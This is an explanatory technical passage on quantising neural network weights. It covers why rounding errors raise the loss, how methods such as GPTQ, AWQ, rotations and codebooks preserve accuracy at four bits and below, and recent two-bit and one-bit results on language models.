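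Removing a bit roughly doubles the rounding step, which roughly quadruples the rise in loss. The factor is slightly larger with the integer grids used here, because the largest integer falls from 127 at 8 bits to 7 at 4 bits, 3 at 3 bits and 1 at 2 bits. If 8-bit rounding raised a model's loss by an unnoticeable 0.0001, the formula would give a rise of 0.03 at 4 bits, 0.18 at 3 bits and 1.6 at 2 bits, which is enough to multiply the perplexity by five. A model can therefore look untouched at 8 bits, slightly worse at 4 and ruined at 2, even though the same formula applies throughout.

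### Why a long move does little damage

Rounding moves a large network far from its original weights. For N weights and a rounding step of s, the straight-line distance between the old and new weights is about s × √(N/12), or more than 9,000 steps for a billion weights. This does little damage because the distance is spread over so many directions.

Suppose a network has a million weights and the loss curves in only one direction, with a curvature of 1,000. A random move has only a tiny component in that direction, so the average curvature along the move is tr(H)/N, or 0.001. A move of the same length entirely along the sharp direction would raise the loss a million times as much. The formula for rounding contains the trace rather than the largest curvature because it assumes that rounding errors have random directions.

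Deliberate changes to the weights require a different kind of result. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) proves one for classifiers. Let γ be the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, and let K be the most that the scores can change per unit of distance moved by the weights. A change in the weights shorter than γ / (√2 × K) cannot alter the prediction, whatever its direction. This limit covers the worst case, so rounding can exceed it many times over and still leave the prediction unchanged.

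### Testing the formula on language models

The best direct test comes from Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*. They proved a version of the formula for a whole model, in which the perplexity rises by

Σ α_l × t_l².

Here t_l² is the relative squared error of layer l, meaning the sum of its squared rounding errors divided by the sum of its squared weights. The constant α_l measures how sensitive the model is to errors in that layer and doesn't depend on the rounding method. The proof assumes that the trained weights are at a local minimum (or that the rounding is unbiased), that the perplexity is smooth nearby, and that the curvature is roughly even within each layer.

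They found the constants by adding random noise to one layer at a time, at 15 different strengths, and recording the perplexity. They then used the constants to predict the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B after real rounding to between 2 and 8 bits. The predictions were close to the measured perplexity above 3 bits and diverged from it below. Because the constants came from random noise, the agreement also supports the argument's weakest assumption, that rounding errors act like noise. However, the test favoured this assumption because the rounding method first mixed the weights with a random rotation, which makes the errors more like noise than those from plain rounding.

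Their published perplexities also allow a rough check of the fourfold rule. The original model had a perplexity of 5.607. One version of their method gave 5.908 at 4.26 bits per weight and 7.110 at 3.25. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, so it rose by 0.052 at 4.26 bits and by 0.237 at 3.25. Using one bit fewer made the increase 4.5 times as large, slightly above the expected factor of four.

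The approximation has to fail at some point because it leaves out higher-order terms. *BARQ* (2026) bounds their size by a constant times the cube of the distance moved. Doubling the step multiplies the curvature term by 4 and this bound by 8, so the omitted terms can eventually exceed the curvature term. Calculus doesn't give the bit-width where that happens, and the figure of 3 bits was measured on one model. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) warns that below that bit-width, ranking methods by layer error may give the opposite order to ranking them by the full model's perplexity.

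Even where the formula holds, an average over the whole network hides large differences between blocks of layers. *HAWQ-V2* (2019) found such differences in the average curvature, h_ii, of two image classifiers, Inception-V3 and ResNet-50. The harm from rounding also depends on the number format. In floating point, the error grows with the size of the weight, and *Q-PACE* shows that each h_ii then counts in proportion to the square of its weight, so most of the damage comes from rounding large weights where h_ii is also large.

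Testing whether curvature causes the damage requires changing the curvature and seeing whether the damage changes with it, because a prediction can match a measurement without identifying the cause. Watts, Li and colleagues did roughly this in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), using a training method called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours weight settings where nearby settings also have a low loss. SAM needs about twice the computation of ordinary training.

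They took OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained two copies on another 50 billion, one with the usual method and one with SAM. The two copies scored almost the same on benchmarks, 43.2 for the usual method and 42.9 for SAM. After rounding to 4 bits, the SAM copy's score had dropped 40 per cent less, even though they measured both drops from 43.2, which counts SAM's lower starting score against it. In models with 60 million weights trained on 24 billion tokens, 4-bit rounding raised the loss by 0.14 with the usual method and by 0.08 with SAM. Random noise in the weights also did less damage to the SAM models.

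This is good evidence that the loss landscape around the trained weights determines how well a model survives rounding. It doesn't quite test the formula, because Watts and colleagues didn't check the curvature approximation for rounding errors. They checked it only for weight changes made by further training, where it usually overestimated the damage.

### When errors average out, and when they don't

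The averaging explanation concerns a single layer. A node adds up thousands of products, each with its own small error. The positive and negative errors partly cancel, but the products themselves often cancel too.

Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of σ and the largest is 3σ. Chen and colleagues' measurements showed that this is realistic when short blocks of weights share a scale. At 4 bits, the step is 3σ/7 = 0.43σ. The typical rounding error is the step divided by √12, which is 0.12σ, or 12 per cent of a typical weight.

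| Bits | Largest integer | Step | Typical error, as a share of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 127 | 0.024σ | 0.7% |
| 6 | 31 | 0.097σ | 2.8% |
| 4 | 7 | 0.43σ | 12% |
| 3 | 3 | 1.0σ | 29% |

If a node has n inputs, all of size 1, and the products of weights and inputs have random signs, their sum is typically about √n × σ, because a sum of n independent random terms grows as √n. The rounding errors also have random signs, so at 4 bits they add up to about √n × 0.12σ. With 100 inputs, the output is about 10σ and the noise 1.2σ. With 10,000 inputs, they are about 100σ and 12σ. The noise is 12 per cent of the output in both cases, so making a layer wider does not reduce the relative noise.

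But when the products reinforce each other, as they do when the inputs match the pattern a node detects, adding inputs makes the noise a smaller share of the output. Suppose each product averages 0.2σ in the same direction. With 100 inputs, the output is about 20σ, and the noise of 1.2σ is 6 per cent of it. With 10,000 inputs, the output is about 2,000σ, and the noise is 0.6 per cent of it. The output grows as n while the noise still grows as √n, so the noise's share of the output falls as 1/√n.

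Trained nodes presumably lie between these cases, and the same node may behave differently for different inputs. So averaging could explain why wide networks are especially tolerant, but only to the extent that their products reinforce each other. That extent would have to be measured in large language models. The curvature tests don't determine it, because tr(H) combines the effects of all the layers.

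Even without any reinforcement, 12 per cent noise in every layer may be harmless. Most language models add each layer's output to a running total. If 100 layers contributed independent outputs of equal size, each with 12 per cent noise, the total would also have 12 per cent noise, because the signal and the noise both grow as the square root of the number of layers. This estimate leaves out how the noisy total affects later layers. Noise of this size at the output should change the model's choice only when the top options score almost equally.

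The calculation also shows how much error a coarse scale can cause. With one scale per channel, a quarter of Chen and colleagues' tensors had crest factors above 11.97, and at that value the typical 4-bit error is 49 per cent.

At very few bits, the rounding errors are no longer random. If the largest weight is 3σ and the only integers available are −1, 0 and 1, every weight smaller than 1.5σ in magnitude becomes zero. That is 87 per cent of the weights if they follow a bell curve. The error in each of these weights is the negative of the weight itself, so the errors remove part of the signal instead of adding noise that averaging could cancel.

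### Many good settings, some of them on the grid

Good settings on the grid can exist without being anywhere near the place where ordinary training ends.

*Role of Synaptic Stochasticity in Training Low-Precision Neural Networks* (Baldassi, Gerace and colleagues, 2018) studies the simplest case, a single node whose N weights can each be only +1 or −1. The node has to give the right sign for M random input patterns. When M/N is above about 0.83, almost certainly no setting of the weights gets every pattern right. Below that ratio, exponentially many settings do, but most are isolated, meaning that the nearest other solution differs in a sizeable fraction of the weights. Isolated solutions don't tolerate noise, and search methods hardly ever find them.

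Other solutions lie close together in dense regions. These regions contain exponentially many solutions, but they are still exponentially rare compared with the isolated ones. A network with weights in such a region still works, or nearly works, after some of those weights flip.

To reach these regions, Baldassi and colleagues trained probabilities instead of weights. Each weight i had a number m_i between −1 and 1, and was +1 with probability (1 + m_i)/2. Gradient descent changed the m_i to make correct answers more likely when the program drew the weights at random. This penalises isolated solutions, because most random draws near one of them give wrong answers. As training went on, the m_i moved towards −1 or 1 by themselves, and the final weights were their signs. With up to 10,001 weights, this simple method found perfect solutions up to a ratio of about 0.63, while specialised algorithms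 reach between 0.6 and 0.74.

They then counted the solutions at each distance from the ones that this kind of training favours, and found other solutions arbitrarily close once the m_i were near enough to −1 or 1. When they took typical solutions with real-valued weights and kept only the signs, the nearest binary solution was still a fixed fraction of the weights away. So for this node, plain rounding to one bit fails even though there are huge numbers of good one-bit solutions, and the noise during training makes the difference. This fits the damage that Merolla and colleagues saw when they kept only the signs of a normally trained network.

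The counts rely on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is usually reliable but not rigorous. They also apply only to one node and random patterns. Baldassi and colleagues used the training method on a network with three hidden layers and binary weights, which misclassified about 1.7 per cent of handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard and fairly easy test, but the analysis of solution regions doesn't extend to that network.

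### Quantised networks inside random ones

Other researchers ask how large a random network must be to contain a good low-precision network. The strong lottery ticket hypothesis is the claim that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that already does the task, so one only has to prune, which means setting the unwanted weights to zero. Earlier work had shown that pruned binary networks can approximate a given network. In *Quantization vs Pruning*, Kumar and Natale (2025) proved that pruning can reproduce the given network exactly if that network is itself quantised.

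The construction replaces each weight of the target network with many two-step paths through the random network. Each path contributes the product of its two random weights, and the construction keeps only paths whose products add up to the target weight. Finding these paths amounts to finding a subset of random integers with a given sum. Twenty random integers between −1,000 and 1,000 have about a million subsets, whose sums mostly lie within a few thousand of zero, so a small target number usually has hundreds of subsets that add up to it exactly. In general, there are many solutions when there are more integers than bits in each integer.

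If the allowed weights are spaced δ apart between −1 and 1, and the target network has layers of width d, a random network can be pruned to produce the target if it has twice the depth and a width proportional to d × log₂(1/δ). For a given d, the width grows only in proportion to the number of bits. A counting argument shows that one can't do much better. A d × d layer with 2/δ + 1 possible values for each weight can be any of (2/δ + 1)^(d²) different tables, while pruning a network of n weights gives at most 2^n results, so n must be at least d² × log₂(2/δ + 1) to produce every table. With δ = 1/8, that is about 4.1 random weights for each weight of the target.

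This theorem relates precision to over-parameterisation, but it has little bearing on rounding a trained language model. Its upper bound on the probability of failure is the number of target weights times a term proportional to (log₂(1/δ))^(−1/7), which shrinks extremely slowly as precision increases. If the unstated constant in that term is 1, the guarantee for a target with only ten weights needs more than ten million bits of precision. The theorem also covers pruning a random network, not rounding a trained one, and finding the right subsets can be very hard. Kumar and Natale leave networks with attention, the mechanism at the centre of language models, as an open problem.

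*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* comes closer to the practical case, arguing that accurate quantised models should exist near a large trained language model, even if nobody has an efficient way to find them. But the argument again relies on the Hessian and requires its main directions to involve many weights to a similar degree, so it depends on curvature rather than on counting solutions.

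Language models may not be over-parameterised in the relevant sense. OLMo-2-1B was trained on about 4,000 tokens per weight, too many for it to fit them all. Larger models do tolerate lower precision better, as the Qwen3 results showed. Spare weights could explain this, but so could lower relative curvature or more averaging.

### Does the noise in training lead to tolerant solutions?

In practice, gradient descent uses a small random batch of examples at each step, so its gradients are noisy. A long-standing idea is that this noise moves the weights out of narrow valleys and leaves them in wide ones, known as flat minima. If so, tolerance to rounding would be a by-product of ordinary training.

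Gradient descent can't settle in a valley that is too sharp for its learning rate. If w is the distance from the bottom of the valley in a direction with curvature λ, the gradient is λw, and a step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηλ)w. If λ is greater than 2/η, the factor is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last and the weights leave the valley. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is a curvature of 20. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reviews evidence that training on all the data at once pushes the largest curvature up to about this limit, while small batches usually keep it lower. The noise from small batches is also strongest in the sharply curved directions, so it drives the weights out of sharp valleys better than equally strong noise spread evenly across all directions would.

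The standard objection comes from a 2017 paper by Dinh and colleagues. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) summarises it as showing that one can rewrite a network that performs well to make its minimum as sharp as one likes. Suppose a network with two weights computes v × max(0, u × x), and the correct output for x = 1 is 1. The squared-error loss is (uv − 1)², and the trace of its Hessian at a perfect fit is 2u² + 2v². The trace is 4 when u = v = 1 and about 200 when u = 10 and v = 0.1, yet both networks give the same output for every input. Curvature therefore can't by itself explain why a network does well on new data.

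The objection is much weaker for rounding. If each layer has its own scale, the step grows and shrinks with the weights. In the example, the step for u becomes ten times larger while its second derivative becomes a hundred times smaller, and the reverse happens for v. The expected damage stays the same because each product of squared step and second derivative does. Malinovskii and colleagues' formula has this property because it uses relative errors. Rescaling can still matter if the two layers share a scale, or if it affects only some of the weights that share one. Researchers who study performance on new data have responded to the objection by defining measures of flatness that rescaling can't change, and *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) cites several, including relative flatness and one based on information geometry. A large comparison by Jiang and colleagues in 2020 found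 that measures based on sharpness predicted performance on new data better than the alternatives.

Measuring the damage from rounding directly also avoids the problem. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, rounded hundreds of intermediate versions of openly published language models. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, the error from 4-bit rounding rose early on, then stayed fairly constant while the learning rate was constant, over about 10 trillion tokens. When the developers lowered the learning rate at the end, the loss fell and the rounding error rose sharply. This fits the idea that a high learning rate keeps the weights out of narrow valleys and a low one lets them settle in. Whether longer training also makes models more fragile is disputed. In the small models Watts and colleagues trained, higher peak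 learning rates also reduced the damage from 4-bit rounding, even at ten times the rate that gave the best unrounded model.

Averaging the weights of several training runs also helped. The developers of OLMo 2 had trained copies of their larger models on different orderings of the final data and averaged them. The averaged models lost less from 3-bit rounding than any of the copies. Plausibly, the copies lay on different sides of the same valley and the average fell nearer the middle.

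The learning rate changes many things at once, and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues say it may not cause the damage directly, so this evidence doesn't isolate the noise as the cause. Later stages of SmolLM3's training also had large effects. Training on longer texts made the model easier to round, and the next stage, which taught it general reasoning, made it much harder to round.

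## How do rounding methods keep accuracy at four bits and below?

Good rounding methods accept larger errors in some weights to reduce errors in the model's outputs. They use four main ideas: adjusting other weights to cancel an error, giving important channels a finer step, spreading large values out before rounding, and rounding several weights together. At about 4 bits per weight, the best-known methods all keep the model close to the original. Near 2 bits, their results differ widely, and even the best methods reduce the model's reasoning ability somewhat, especially in small models.

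### Cancelling one error with another

The formula for the expected rise in loss assumed that the rounding errors of different weights are independent. GPTQ, which Frantar and colleagues published in 2022, makes the errors depend on each other so that they partly cancel. The idea comes from older work on pruning, particularly Optimal Brain Surgeon, a 1993 method that removed one weight and adjusted the others to compensate.

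GPTQ rounds the weights one layer at a time, using the trained weights, their scales and some sample text. It runs the text through the model to record the layer's inputs, then looks for rounded weights that keep the squared error between the layer's new and original outputs small on that text.

Suppose a node has two weights whose inputs each have a mean square of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so that they usually rise and fall together. If the rounded weights differ from the originals by δ₁ and δ₂, the mean squared error of the output is

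δ₁² + δ₂² + 1.8 δ₁δ₂.

Rounding the first weight fixes δ₁ at some error e. The second weight can still take any value, and the squared output error is smallest when δ₂ = −0.9e. It is then e² + 0.81e² − 1.62e² = 0.19e², which is 81 per cent less than if the second weight had not moved. Rounding the second weight from its new value adds an error r to δ₂, which brings the total to 0.19e² + r².

For example, take the weights 0.31 and −0.12 from the earlier four-weight node, with a step of 0.07. The first weight rounds to 0.28, so e is −0.03. GPTQ then moves the second weight from −0.12 to −0.093, which rounds to −0.07. Plain rounding would have given −0.14. GPTQ increases the second weight's error from 0.02 to 0.05, but reduces the mean squared output error from 0.0024 to 0.0007.

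With more weights, an error e in weight i changes each unrounded weight j by e × (H⁻¹)_ji / (H⁻¹)_ii. H is the Hessian of the layer's squared error, restricted to weight i and the weights still unrounded, and it depends only on the inputs. GPTQ's slower predecessor chose the next weight separately for each row of the layer (Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues, 2025, *The Geometry of LLM Quantization*). GPTQ uses the same order for all rows, so they can share one set of calculations. The amount of computation still grows as the cube of the layer's width, but it is practical. In one test, GPTQ took 16 minutes on one processor to round Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion weights (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *BPDQ*).

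### The same problem in geometry

GPTQ turned out to be equivalent to an algorithm that László Babai published in 1986 for a problem about lattices. A lattice is the set of points reached by adding whole-number multiples of some fixed arrows. Each weight's arrow is the change in the node's outputs on the sample text when that weight moves by one step. Every possible rounding is then a lattice point, and the original outputs are a target somewhere between the points. The best rounding is the lattice point nearest to the target, but even finding one within a constant factor of the smallest distance is NP-hard in general.

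Babai's algorithm divides the lattice into parallel planes, moves the target to the nearest plane, and repeats the process inside that plane, which has one fewer dimension. Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues proved that GPTQ makes the same rounding decisions if both go through the weights in the same order. *The Lattice Geometry of Neural Network Quantization* (Birnick, 2025) gives a shorter, independent proof. Babai's algorithm works with the outputs and GPTQ works with the weights, and a projection turns each step of one into a step of the other.

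The equivalence also gives GPTQ an error guarantee. If all the weights of a node have the same step s, the mean squared output error is

at most (s²/4) × Σ d_i, and about (s²/12) × Σ d_i on average,

where d_i is the part of input i's mean square that the inputs of the still-unrounded weights cannot predict. The average assumes that the steps are small.

In the two-weight example, the values of d are 0.19 and 1, which sum to 1.19. Plain rounding has an average error of (s²/12) × 2, because each input counts in full. GPTQ therefore reduces the average error by 40 per cent. It reduces the worst-case error by 69 per cent, because plain rounding can make two half-step errors in the same direction. If the inputs were uncorrelated, GPTQ would not improve on plain rounding.

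The guarantee holds only if no weight leaves the grid. The corrections can push a weight past the largest allowed value, and clipping it can then cause an arbitrarily large error. Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues describe two methods that avoid this. One stores the few overflowing weights separately. The other allows integers of any size and saves space with Huffman coding, which gives common values shorter codes. The Huffman version had the lowest perplexity of the methods they compared on Qwen3-8B. They also note that MXFP4 and NVFP4 clip very little, because the scale of each small block comes from its largest weight.

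A more basic limitation of GPTQ is that it minimises each layer's error separately, which doesn't necessarily minimise the error of the whole model. Sukthanker and Cameron tested this on a 2-bit version of Qwen3-1.7B. They froze all the rounded integers and trained only the scales and a few normalisation constants, less than 1 per cent of the model, to match the original model's predictions. Training raised the average relative output error of blocks of layers from 0.079 to 0.094, measured with the original model's inputs. But it reduced the KL divergence between the two models' predictions from 1.30 to 0.57 nats and raised the MATH-500 score from 14.8 to 47.5. The new scales made errors in some layers offset errors in others, which a method that treats each layer separately can't do.

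### Giving important channels a finer step

Multiplying a weight by c and dividing its input by c leaves their product unchanged. If we round the weight after multiplying it, dividing the input by c also divides the effect of the rounding error by c, as long as the rounding step stays the same. With a step of 0.07, for example, the weight −0.12 rounds to −0.14, an error of 0.02. Multiplied by 3, the weight becomes −0.36, which rounds to −0.35. That is equivalent to an original weight of about −0.117, so the error falls to about 0.003. The step doesn't change because 0.36 is still smaller than the largest weight in the group, 0.49. Multiplying by 5 would give −0.6, and the whole group would need a coarser step.

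AWQ (activation-aware weight quantisation), published in 2024, applies a scaling factor to each input channel, meaning all the weights in a layer that multiply the same input. It measures the typical size of each channel's activations on sample text and gives larger factors to channels with larger activations, because errors in their weights do more harm. It tries several strengths of scaling and keeps the one with the lowest output error. This search requires no gradients or matrix inverse.

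Dividing the inputs usually adds no computation when the model runs, because the division can be merged into the layer before. Yan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *D2Quant*, apply this to two consecutive matrices in each block of a language model, the up-projection and the down-projection. Multiplying a row of the up-projection by a constant doesn't make it harder to round if each row has its own scale, since the scale absorbs the constant. Dividing the matching column of the down-projection by the same constant can shrink that column's outliers. Their 2-bit method combines this idea with a correction for shifts in the average output of the attention layers. With this method, Qwen3-8B averaged 57.22 on seven tasks, compared with 54.05 for the best earlier method they tested.

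SmoothQuant (2023) uses the same identity to make activations easier to round. Suppose one channel has activations of up to 64 and weights of up to 1, while the activations of the other channels stay below 1. At 8 bits, the activations would need a step of 64/127, or about 0.5, which is far too coarse for the other channels. Dividing the large activations by 8 and multiplying their weights by 8 gives both a maximum of 8. SmoothQuant made 8-bit weights and activations nearly lossless, but it moves part of the difficulty to the weights, whose wider range is harder to round accurately at lower precision.

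Chen, Li and colleagues compared GPTQ and AWQ on Ministral3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, using the same sample text and group sizes.

| Method | Bits per weight (linear layers) | Perplexity | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 9.72 | 85.9 | 54.0 | 73.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.31 | 9.94 | 84.8 | 51.2 | 72.7 |
| AWQ | 4.31 | 9.97 | 83.4 | 52.4 | 72.5 |
| GPTQ | 3.30 | 10.85 | 76.8 | 38.8 | 70.1 |
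| AWQ | 3.30 | 11.03 | 77.4 | 46.6 | 69.3 |
| GPTQ | 2.56 | 19.20 | 12.4 | 2.4 | 45.4 |
| AWQ | 2.56 | 530,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.2 |

At 4.31 bits, the differences between GPTQ and AWQ are small enough to be chance. At 3.30 bits, AWQ solves more of the MATH-500 problems, while GPTQ has slightly better perplexity and MMLU scores. At 2.56 bits, GPTQ badly damages the model and AWQ no longer works at all. Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that protecting the important channels isn't enough when the grid is this coarse. They were testing their own method against these two, so they had little reason to tune either, but that shouldn't favour GPTQ over AWQ.

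### How unequal the weights are

For a single layer, h_ii grows with the square of the weight's input, so the same rounding error does 10,000 times as much damage in a channel whose activations are 100 times as large as usual. Bringing the damage back to the usual level would require a rounding step 100 times finer, or about 6.6 extra bits.

Language models do have such channels. LLM.int8() described them in 2022 as outlier features and found them to be a major obstacle to running large models in 8 bits, so it kept these few channels at 16 bits. Chen, Li and colleagues counted about 43,000 channels in Qwen2.5-7B that were more than ten times the median of their layer. In one out of twenty layers, the largest channel was more than 30,000 times the median.

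After 2-bit rounding with GPTQ, the count fell by 24 per cent and the ratio by 33 per cent. Two other methods stayed much closer to the original on both measures and scored far better on benchmarks. The comparison covers too few methods to show that losing outliers caused GPTQ's lower scores.

Individual weights can be even more important. In 2024 Yu and colleagues reported that removing a single weight, which they called a super weight, from a language model with 7 billion weights raised its perplexity about a thousandfold and reduced its benchmark accuracy to the level of guessing. Super weights are in the down-projection matrix of an early layer, and Yan and colleagues describe down-projection matrices as widely known to be sensitive to rounding. A super weight produces one very large activation that persists through the later layers.

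These findings show that weights are not all equally redundant. They are consistent with the curvature argument, which concerns small random errors, not the deliberate removal of one weight.

However, removing a weight is a 100 per cent error, so the experiment doesn't show that a super weight needs many bits. Like the earlier outlier of −4.9, a super weight also makes rounding coarser for the weights that share its scale. Yu and colleagues found that plain rounding worked with much larger blocks if they kept the super weight at full precision and clipped the other outliers.

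Storing the exceptions separately takes little space. If one weight in a thousand needs 16 bits for its value and 16 for its position, storing them adds only about 0.03 bits per weight on average. SpQR and SqueezeLLM, two methods from 2023, both store a small number of weights this way.

### Spreading outliers by rotation

A rotation can remove outliers without a list of exceptions. If we multiply both the weights w and the inputs x by a rotation matrix R, the output stays the same, since (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x. But each rotated weight is a mixture of all the original weights, so one large value gets spread over the whole group.

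In the four-weight example with the outlier, the weights were 0.31, −0.12, 0.07 and −4.9, and the scale was 0.7. A simple rotation, the Hadamard transform, adds and subtracts the four weights in four different patterns and halves the results:

−2.32, 2.70, 2.51, −2.27.

The largest value is now 2.70, so the scale falls to 2.70 / 7 = 0.39. The same transform turns the inputs 2, −1, 0 and −1 into 0, 2, 1 and 1. After rounding, the node outputs 5.79, compared with 4.9 without the rotation and a correct output of 5.64.

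The effect grows with the size of the group. In a group of n values, a Hadamard transform spreads an outlier of size M across the group in contributions of size M/√n, so with 4,096 values the outlier shrinks by a factor of 64. A transform of that size needs only about 49,000 additions and subtractions and one final scaling, while an arbitrary rotation would take almost 17 million multiplications. Many of the rotations can be merged into the weights in advance, though some have to run each time the model is used.

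QuIP introduced this idea for language models in 2023 and combined it with a rounding rule equivalent to GPTQ. QuIP# (2024) uses Hadamard transforms with random signs. QuaRot (2024) also rotates the activations and the cache, so that the whole computation can run in few bits. SpinQuant (2025) trains the rotations, which takes longer but can fit a particular model better.

Chen, Wu and colleagues compared number formats and found that integers were better than floating point at 4.5 bits per value only with rotation. But rotation can reduce accuracy if an outlier is too large. Suppose one value among 4,096 is 1,000 times the typical size. After rotation, it contributes about 16 times the typical size to every value, so every block needs a much coarser step. Without rotation, in blocks of 16, only the 15 values that share its block would lose accuracy. It is better to store an outlier of this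 size separately.

### Rounding several weights together

At 2 bits, each weight can take only four values. Four evenly spaced values fit a bell curve badly, and even the best four waste codes when weights are rounded one at a time. With the best four, about a third of the weights round to one of the two outer values. For a pair of weights, 4 of the 16 possible codes (25 per cent) give both weights an outer value, but only about 11 per cent of pairs use those codes.

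A codebook method instead rounds a whole group of weights to the nearest entry in a list of allowed groups. AQLM (2024) learns several such lists from the model's weights and represents each group as the sum of one entry from each list. For example, with two lists of 256 entries, each group needs two 8-bit indices. If a group has eight weights, this uses 2 bits per weight, plus a small amount of storage for the lists. The sums give 65,536 possible groups, the same number that eight separate 2-bit weights allow, but AQLM can fit them to the model's actual weights.

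Information theory limits how much a codebook can help. For independent values that follow a bell curve, no code with b bits per value can have a mean squared error below 4^(−b) times the variance, which at 2 bits is 6.25 per cent of the variance. Sukthanker and Cameron calculated that an even four-value grid has an error of 14.6 per cent with the best scale for each group. A perfect codebook would therefore cut the error by a little more than half, about as much as adding 0.6 bits per weight. The gain can be larger if the weights in a group are not independent.

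Larger groups get closer to the limit, but their codebooks grow exponentially. At 2 bits per weight, a full codebook for groups of 8 has 65,536 entries, and one for groups of 16 has more than 4 billion. QuIP# keeps the codebook manageable by using a highly symmetric eight-dimensional lattice called E8. QTIP (2024) avoids a large codebook by computing each weight from a window of stored bits. Each window overlaps the previous one, so the choice for one weight restricts the choices for the next. This gives some of the benefit of a very large group, although finding the best sequence of bits takes more computation than ordinary rounding.

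Chen, Li and colleagues also tested VPTQ, a codebook method from 2024, on Qwen2.5-7B. They reported only its file sizes, but comparing these with the GPTQ file sizes gives an estimate of VPTQ's bits per weight in the linear layers.

| Method | File size (GB) | Bits per weight (linear layers) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.19 | 16 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 71.8 |
| AWQ, 3-bit | 4.54 | 3.30 | 65.6 | 38.0 | 67.2 |
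| GPTQ, 3-bit | 4.54 | 3.30 | 63.5 | 39.4 | 67.5 |
| VPTQ, "3-bit" | 4.51 | about 3.3 | 78.2 | 46.6 | 69.8 |
| VPTQ, "2-bit" | 4.32 | about 3.0 | 67.6 | 33.4 | 65.8 |
| GPTQ, 2-bit | 3.98 | 2.56 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 37.1 |

At about 3.3 bits, the codebook method loses no measurable accuracy in mathematics, while GPTQ and AWQ lose 7 to 12 points. The "2-bit" results are harder to compare because VPTQ's "2-bit" file is closer in size to the 3-bit GPTQ file than to the 2-bit one. Its scores are also close to 3-bit GPTQ's, so much of its apparent advantage at "2 bits" comes from using more bits.

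Codebooks also take far longer to create. Chen, Li and colleagues estimate that VPTQ needs about 160 minutes on four processors for this model, which is 40 times as much total computing time as GPTQ. When the model runs, it has to look up the weights in a table, which hardware supports less well than multiplication by a scale.

### Two bits and one bit in 2026

BPDQ, by Chen, Li and colleagues, is a compromise between an even grid and a codebook. At 2 bits, each group of weights shares three constants, c₀, c₁ and c₂, and each weight equals c₀ + c₁b₁ + c₂b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are its two bits. The four allowed values can therefore be unevenly spaced and differ from group to group. BPDQ alternates between choosing the bits and fitting the constants, and corrects the remaining weights as GPTQ does. It takes about three times as long as GPTQ.

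With BPDQ, Qwen2.5-72B fits on a single consumer graphics card at 2.19 bits per weight. Its scores fall from 90.8 to 83.9 on GSM8K, from 83.4 to 75.9 on MMLU and from 55.8 to 39.4 on MATH-500. Smaller models lose much more. Ministral3-8B falls from 85.9 to 42.5 on GSM8K, even at 2.75 bits per weight.

Perplexity can hide such losses. In one experiment, Sukthanker and Cameron rounded Qwen3-1.7B to 2 bits and then trained it briefly. Its perplexity was then 16.54, slightly better than the original model's 16.67, partly because the training data included Wikipedia, the source of the test text. But its MATH-500 score was still less than half the original's.

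This makes it hard to judge methods tested only on perplexity and short tasks. *BiSCo-LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns small groups of weights into strings of signs, uses a small neural network to reconstruct the weights from them, and then trains the compressed model to imitate the original. For Qwen3-8B at close to 2 bits, the paper reports a perplexity of 10.18, compared with 9.73 for the original, and an average of 68.05 on seven tasks, compared with 69.92.

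Longer training on complete examples of reasoning recovers much of the lost accuracy. Sukthanker and Cameron's final models needed one to two billion tokens of this training. With everything counted, the smallest model uses 2.42 bits per weight and the other two use 2.03.

| Model | MATH-500, before → after | AIME, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 91.2 → 73.0 | 41.4 → 12.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.9 → 92.2 | 71.2 → 46.9 |
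| Qwen3-14B | 97.5 → 94.8 | 73.6 → 57.7 |

Getting to 1 bit without this kind of training is much harder. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculated in *All for 1-Bit* that earlier "1-bit" methods that avoid it use 2.5 to 3.5 bits per weight, because they also store scales, lists of important weights and other extra data. Their method, AF1, uses exactly 1.0 bit per weight in the linear layers, including the scales.

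AF1 replaces each weight matrix with the product of two matrices of signs and some scales. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the two factors could be 4,096 by 2,048 and 2,048 by 4,096, which gives one sign for each original weight. The real factors are slightly smaller, to leave room for the scales. Each reconstructed weight is a sum of about 2,000 terms, so it can take many values, whereas a single matrix of signs would allow only two values per scale. AF1 also gives more capacity to the layers that affect the loss most, then adjusts the scales to match the original model's predictions.

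The table gives the average score on seven short tasks.

| Model | 16 bits | AF1, 2.5 bits | AF1, 1.0 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 72.5 | 67.4 | 45.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 79.1 | 72.3 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.1 | 68.0 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.5 | 70.3 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.4 | 72.5 | 64.3 |

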